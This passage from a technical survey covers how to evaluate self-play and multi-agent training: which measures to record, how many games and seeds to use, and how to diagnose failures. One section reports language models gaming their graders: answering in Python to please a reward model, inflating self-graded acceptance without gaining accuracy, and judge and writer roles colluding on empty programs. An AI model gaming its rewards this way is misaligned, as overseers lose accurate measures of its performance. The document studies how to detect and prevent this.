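Too little entropy in the solver can also cut off the proposer's reward. If the solver has a 50% chance on a problem, eight attempts will almost always include both successes and failures. If its chance is 99%, all eight succeed 92% of the time, and the only feedback to the proposer is that the problem was too easy. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a different algorithm, the solver's entropy collapsed, its success rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The final result was practically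 the same as with no proposer. Freezing the proposer was not a full remedy, because the solver soon mastered the fixed range of problems and useful ones became scarce.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small model to agree with itself on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. Counting how often it chose each letter would reveal this without an answer key. A bonus for randomness could prevent the collapse, but in some settings a bonus strong enough to prevent it was too weak to reverse it, so it helps to monitor entropy from the start of training.

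### When the model pleases its grader

Python and Lean can check an answer mechanically. For open-ended requests, the reward usually comes from another model, and the solver can learn to earn higher rewards from it without giving better answers.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one model both write instructions, as the proposer, and follow them, as the solver. A separate reward model scored the responses. The solver tried to raise the score and the proposer tried to lower it, so the game was zero-sum. In some experiments, play degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. Measuring the share of answers that contained code would have been a simple way to detect this.

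To remedy this, Kuba and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model rate each exchange for quality, and they added the rating to both roles' rewards. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. Their benchmark comparison provides little evidence about the remedy, because the versions with and without it beat the original model in 40.6% and 40.1% of comparisons respectively, and the benchmark used a different reward model from the one that had favoured Python.

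Training the grader alongside the solver creates further opportunities for degenerate equilibria. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to judge pairs of them, and they describe how the two roles can "collude". The judge gets a reward of up to 1 for scoring a pair correctly. If it misjudges half of all plausible wrong programs, it gets 0.5 on average for a pair of them, but it gets 1 for two empty programs because they are obviously wrong. The writer gets 0 in both cases, so writing empty programs instead of plausible wrong ones raises the combined reward. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

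They also had to stop the judge from giving every program a middling score, which guaranteed it half the maximum reward. The judge now earns nothing unless its score is within 0.2 of the truth. *Sci-CoE* (2026) describes a related weakness in graders rewarded for agreeing with the solver. These graders can pass almost everything by checking only trivial features such as format.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a self-graded score can diverge from true accuracy. A model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained to produce answers it would accept. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key that was kept out of training. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model trained on the answer key instead, the judge's scores did not inflate.

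Other judges were fooled too. The table shows how many wrong answers each check accepted after training.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Same model scores the answer | 91% |
| Larger model from the same family scores it | 77% |
| Same model, told to recompute the answer | 72% |
| Three models from different families must all accept | 55% |
| Same model writes its own answer first, then compares | 1% |

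The recompute and answer-first figures come from a subset of 128 problems. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it failed because plausible answers misled it, not because the maths was too hard.

The experiment deliberately handicapped the solver by requiring a terse answer format that suppressed its reasoning. Since only wrong answers can inflate the score, the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. When the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 0.09. With a different model, the score inflated in three of five random seeds, so a single run without inflation is weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

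Response length would have been an unreliable signal here, because the wrong answers that fooled the judge got shorter in the first model, while responses in the second model's inflated runs got longer.

Zhou also used independent solving as the reward, accepting the model's answer only if it matched one the judge had worked out without seeing it. In three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy at maths hardly changed. The method also works only if the judge can solve the problems and a program can compare the answers exactly, which rules out most open-ended writing.

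## Which measures to record during training

Zhou detected the inflated grades with an answer key that the model never trained on. Most multi-agent tasks have no answer key. Some substitutes use data that training already produces, while others need thousands of extra games or a new training run. Researchers who save checkpoints can run these more demanding tests later, on the period when something went wrong.

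| Measure | Detects | Misses | Cost | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, for each seat or role | Reward-scale bugs, one side falling behind | Shared decline, cycles, exploits of the reward | Almost none | Continuously |
| Win rate or rating against training partners | One side falling behind | Shared decline, cycles | Almost none | Continuously |
| Game length and reason for ending | Stalling, forfeits | Exploits that leave length unchanged | Almost none | Continuously |
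| Behaviour counts and entropy | Known tricks, inactivity, narrowing play | Tricks nobody thought to count | Small, plus storage | Continuously |
| Payoffs to people outside the game | Harm to buyers or the public | Harms the simulator leaves out | Small | Continuously |
| Win rate against outside opponents | Shared decline, forgetting | Weaknesses those opponents don't exploit | About 1,560 games to detect a 5-point fall | Checkpoints |
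| Known answers (solver, answer key, test positions) | Wrong moves or judgements where tested | Errors elsewhere | Small once the answers exist | Checkpoints |
| Exact exploitability | Any weakness, in two-player zero-sum games | Flawed rewards, bad equilibria | Seconds or minutes in mid-sized games, impossible in large ones | Checkpoints |
| Checkpoint table | Cycles, forgetting | Weaknesses all checkpoints share | 190 pairings for 20 checkpoints | End |
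| Trained exploiter | Weaknesses a learner can find | Weaknesses it fails to find | A new training run per policy | End, or on suspicion |
| Cross-play | Private conventions | Habits that all runs share | Several full training runs | End |
| Forced deviations | Whether partners punish a change | Better-planned deviations | Few games | End |
| Removing an agent, its observations or its messages | Idle agents, memorized moves, unused messages | Skills the task doesn't need | Few games, or retraining for a firmer answer | End |
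| Search for bad starting positions | Errors in unusual situations | Errors no reference policy avoids | Many short games | End |

The known-answers row covers several checks. Where a perfect solver exists, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) measures the error in the agent's position estimates, the value lost by its chosen moves, and its results in full games against the solver. An agent that overestimates every position by the same amount still picks the best moves, so measuring only the error in its estimates could make a perfect player look weak.

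Some behaviour statistics also need a baseline, because they can be above zero by chance. Tessera and colleagues recompute theirs on shuffled game records and count a result only if the real records score higher.

### Adjusting the set to the game

In a two-player zero-sum game, the most useful measures to add to the continuous ones are exploitability and results against outside opponents. If the game is too large to compute exploitability, use results against an exploiter instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the same exploiter algorithm and settings for every policy being compared.

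In a cooperative game, average reward measures the team's success, so the main measures to add to it are cross-play and counts of how the agents work together. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained teams to divide up tasks spread over a map. When several agents chose the same task, all but the nearest had to sit idle for a step. Average returns differed by at most 1% in 121 of 276 comparisons between algorithms, but in 38 of those 121, one algorithm's agents were forced to idle at least twice as often as the other's. Each average comes from five seeds, so some of these differences may be noise.

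Low interference between agents isn't always a good sign. In a simulated warehouse, a team with a cancelled-movement rate of 0.0016 made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while a team with a rate of 0.0227 made 2.7. The first team's agents rarely got in each other's way because they did so little.

In other general-sum games, researchers need to record each agent's reward separately, an estimate of the highest total reward the group could reach, and the payoffs to anyone outside the game who is affected by it. Forcing agents to deviate helps explain why an outcome is stable, but it doesn't show whether the outcome is good.

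For language models, the priority is to plot the training reward beside true accuracy, measured on questions and answers that neither role sees in training. Recording entropy, response length and the share of tasks in the largest topic takes little extra effort. If a model grades its own answers, a person or a program needs to check a sample of those it accepts.

### Choosing outside opponents

A good pool of opponents covers several strengths and origins, such as hand-written strategies, agents from other seeds and agents from other algorithms. Opponents that the agent beats about 20–80% of the time are the most informative. If the agent already wins 99% of games against an opponent, its win rate against that opponent can hardly rise, even if the agent improves. It is useful to record results for each opponent separately, because a collapse against one of ten may barely change the average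 win rate.

A random player is too weak to be the only probe. If exploiting a weakness takes a particular sequence of ten moves and each move has five options, a random player will find it about once in ten million attempts. A competent opponent could play that sequence every game.

An opponent is no longer held out once it influences training, including when a researcher uses results against it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and a researcher plays 100 games with each. The best will appear to win about 59% by luck alone. Testing that checkpoint on new games removes the effect of luck, but not any real fit to those particular opponents, which can build up when a researcher repeatedly uses them to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

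The simplest protection is to split the pool, using one part during development and keeping the other for a single final test. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) similarly separates its results against five opponents seen in training from those against five unseen ones.

A behaviour count also stops being independent evidence of good coordination once agents are penalized for that behaviour during training. When Cardei and colleagues penalized agents for choosing the same task, clashes fell by 4–22% depending on the algorithm, while the return from the tasks changed by less than 0.4%.

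### How many games

If an agent wins a share p of n games, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a win rate near 50%, that is about 10 percentage points with 100 games and 3 with 1,000. Comparing two checkpoints takes more games, because both win rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs:

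n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A fall from 50% to 45% gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 games at each checkpoint.

A large total number of games can include only a small sample of the case being tested. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) tested whether one chess opening scored worse than nine others. The test combined 2,700 games, but only 270 used that opening. Based on simulations, the test had about a 36% chance of detecting a four-point gap.

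Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has changed. A researcher who sees a sudden drop should test that checkpoint again on new games before acting on the result.

### How many training runs

More games give a more precise measurement of one trained policy. They don't show what the same method would produce with another seed.

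In the painting game, for example, Singh tested eight of the ten agents over 100 games each and the other two over 500. If all 1,800 games were treated as one sample, the average win rate of 77.1% would have a 95% margin of about 2 points. But there are only ten observations of the training method, one per agent. The agents' win rates have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so the standard error is 12.6 / √10, or about 4 points, and the 95% margin is about 9. Unlimited games with each agent would have reduced the standard deviation only to about 12 points.

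In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark where teams of agents defend a computer network. Repeated evaluations of one published policy gave a 95% interval about 22 points wide. When they trained three new policies with a repaired version of the published code, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190, a spread of 127 points.

For language models, using many test questions can give false confidence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats evaluation prompts as repeated measurements of one trained policy, which cannot replace independent training runs.

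*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs with the same kind of power calculation. Each method needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models, applies this formula with a measured σ of about 5 points. The last column below uses the painting game's σ of 12.6 instead.

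| Difference to detect | Games per checkpoint, from 50% | Runs per method, σ = 5 | Runs per method, σ = 12.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 4 | 25 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 16 | 100 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 44 | 277 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 99 | 623 |

The smallest run counts are optimistic, because a few seeds give a poor estimate of σ. *CRAX* (2026) trained single agents on eight tasks and found that the margin of error was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

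Rare collapses are even harder to rule out. If ten runs all finish without one, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Cross-play pairings that share a seed aren't independent. Eight seeds make 28 pairings, but one odd agent appears in seven of them. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* therefore uses each seed in only one pairing when estimating uncertainty. Its agents averaged 4.89 with partners from other seeds and 4.85 with partners whose training code also differed in details. Varying only the seed was adequate in this experiment, but it covered only one game and one method. Each seed took up to nine hours on a graphics processor.

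### A protocol for cooperative games

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022. About a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and many did not report how often the agents were evaluated or over how many episodes. The choice of tasks could also change the conclusion. In published results for 14 StarCraft maps, QMIX outperformed another algorithm, VDN, but on a plausible selection of six of those maps the two performed equally well.

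Their protocol sets these defaults:

- Train each algorithm ten times, for 2 million steps.
- Play 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 steps, recording the return and a task-specific measure such as win rate.
- Play 320 more episodes with the best policy found in training.
- Combine the final scores with an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half, and calculate its uncertainty by resampling the runs.

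Replaying the best policy guards well against lucky checkpoints. The other defaults are better suited to comparing typical performance than to finding degenerate outcomes. With 32 episodes, one run's win rate has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a single evaluation would reveal only a large collapse. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, so it might hardly change if two of ten runs on a task collapsed. Researchers should therefore plot every run as well.

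The evaluation also pairs the agents with their training partners, so a team with a private code could score perfectly. Adding cross-play between the ten runs would require no further training.

### Comparing algorithms through their seeds

When agents have different interests, they have no shared team return by which to compare algorithms. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) instead treats the choice of algorithm as a move in a larger game, the meta-game. It compares 17 methods, including three hand-written strategies, in a negotiation game where two players divide goods they value differently.

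The study used ten seeds per method and simulated 20,000 games for each pairing of policies. It then drew ten seeds per method at random with replacement and treated each method as an even mix of the policies drawn. This produced a table of average payoffs between methods, from which it calculated an equilibrium and other statistics. Repeating this process a million times showed how much the results depended on the seeds. The repetitions needed no new games, but the original payoffs required at least 200 million.

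The main statistic, equilibrium regret, is how much less a method earns against the equilibrium mix than the best available reply does. Nash averaging also scores methods against the equilibrium mix. In one version of the negotiation game, a PPO method that searched before each move came third by average payoff but eighth by regret. Li and Wellman warn that success against weak strategies can distort the average, although the average may be the better guide if an agent will meet weak opponents.

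### What recent papers report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report more than average reward, but their additional measures vary widely. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability in mid-sized games and head-to-head results in larger ones. Rudolph and colleagues reported both measures for the same games. *ShuttleArena* reports ratings from five seeds and a table of 30 checkpoints from one run. It also places agents in fixed situations to see how their shots and movement change.

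Studies often use smaller samples than the calculations above suggest are needed. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a 50-point Elo difference from win rates takes 356 games per pairing, but its tournament used 10–18 replications per pairing and relied on combining results across 28 pairings.

Rice and colleagues examined five published tables comparing network defenders. None gave all the details needed to compare the scores, such as which trained policy produced them, how it sampled its actions and which attacker it faced. The benchmark's standard script fixes the randomness of the network but not of the policy, so evaluations of identical policies differed by up to 14.9 points.

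### Searching for positions where a policy fails

An exploiter has to learn to reach a position where its opponent plays badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, which skips that step by searching directly for starting positions where existing reference policies do better than the policy under test.

MADRID was tested on TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days on an 11-a-side football game. The reference policies were 48 of TiZero's earlier checkpoints and the game's three built-in bots. Each starting position specifies where 20 players and the ball are. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells, assigns each starting position to the cell containing the ball, and keeps the worst position found so far for each combination of cell and reference policy.

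At each step, the method picks a stored position, moves the players and ball slightly at random, and estimates TiZero's regret:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result over four games, where a game counts as 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. If the reference scores in three of its four games and the fourth is goalless, while TiZero playing itself from the same position produces no goals, the estimated regret is 0.75. The new position replaces the one stored for its cell if the new position has higher regret.

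TiZero did slightly better than the references when play started from random positions, but the references scored against it about 70% of the time from the positions MADRID found. Watching these games showed that TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, sometimes shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball.

High regret can arise either because the reference plays well or because TiZero scores an own goal. As with exploiters, the highest scores need checking on new games. The search can put players anywhere, so some positions may never occur in a normal match. If none of the references plays a position well, the method will miss the error.

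### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a two-player zero-sum run produces these figures, with 2,000 games against outside opponents at each checkpoint.

| Measure | Checkpoint 40 | Checkpoint 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward over both seats | 0 | 0 |
| Wins in decided self-play games | 50% | 50% |
| Self-play games that time out | 5% | 30% |
| Wins against outside opponents | 60% | 45% |

The first two rows would look the same in a healthy run. The 15-point fall in the last row is well beyond its margin of error of about 3 points, so checkpoint 60 wins less often against these opponents. The rise in timeouts suggests stalling, but it doesn't prove that stalling caused the fall.

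The next test is to split the outside games into wins, losses and timeouts, which requires no new games. For example, checkpoint 40 might have 60% wins, 35% losses and 5% timeouts.

If checkpoint 60 has 45% wins, 35% losses and 20% timeouts, it loses no more often than before but fails to finish games it used to win. The researcher should continue the timed-out games with a longer limit. If most of them end in wins, the agent is just slow. If they still don't end, the researcher can tell from the records whether the agent was giving up a lead or avoiding a loss.

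If checkpoint 60 instead has 45% wins, 50% losses and 5% timeouts, stalling doesn't explain the fall. The self-play timeouts are then probably a habit that the agent shares with its training partner. The researcher should play checkpoint 60 against checkpoint 40:

- **Checkpoint 60 loses.** The agent has forgotten something or the run is cycling. A table of all the checkpoints can separate a steady decline from alternating wins and losses.
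- **Checkpoint 60 wins.** The agent has improved against its own past while getting worse against outsiders, which points to co-adaptation. Training an exploiter against each checkpoint, with the same budget, would test whether the newer one is also easier to beat.

All of these tests concern a single run. To find out whether the training method causes the problem, the researcher needs to repeat training with other seeds, and then compare any remedy with the original method over new runs. The final comparison should use the reserved part of the pool, because the outside opponents used to choose the remedy are no longer held out.
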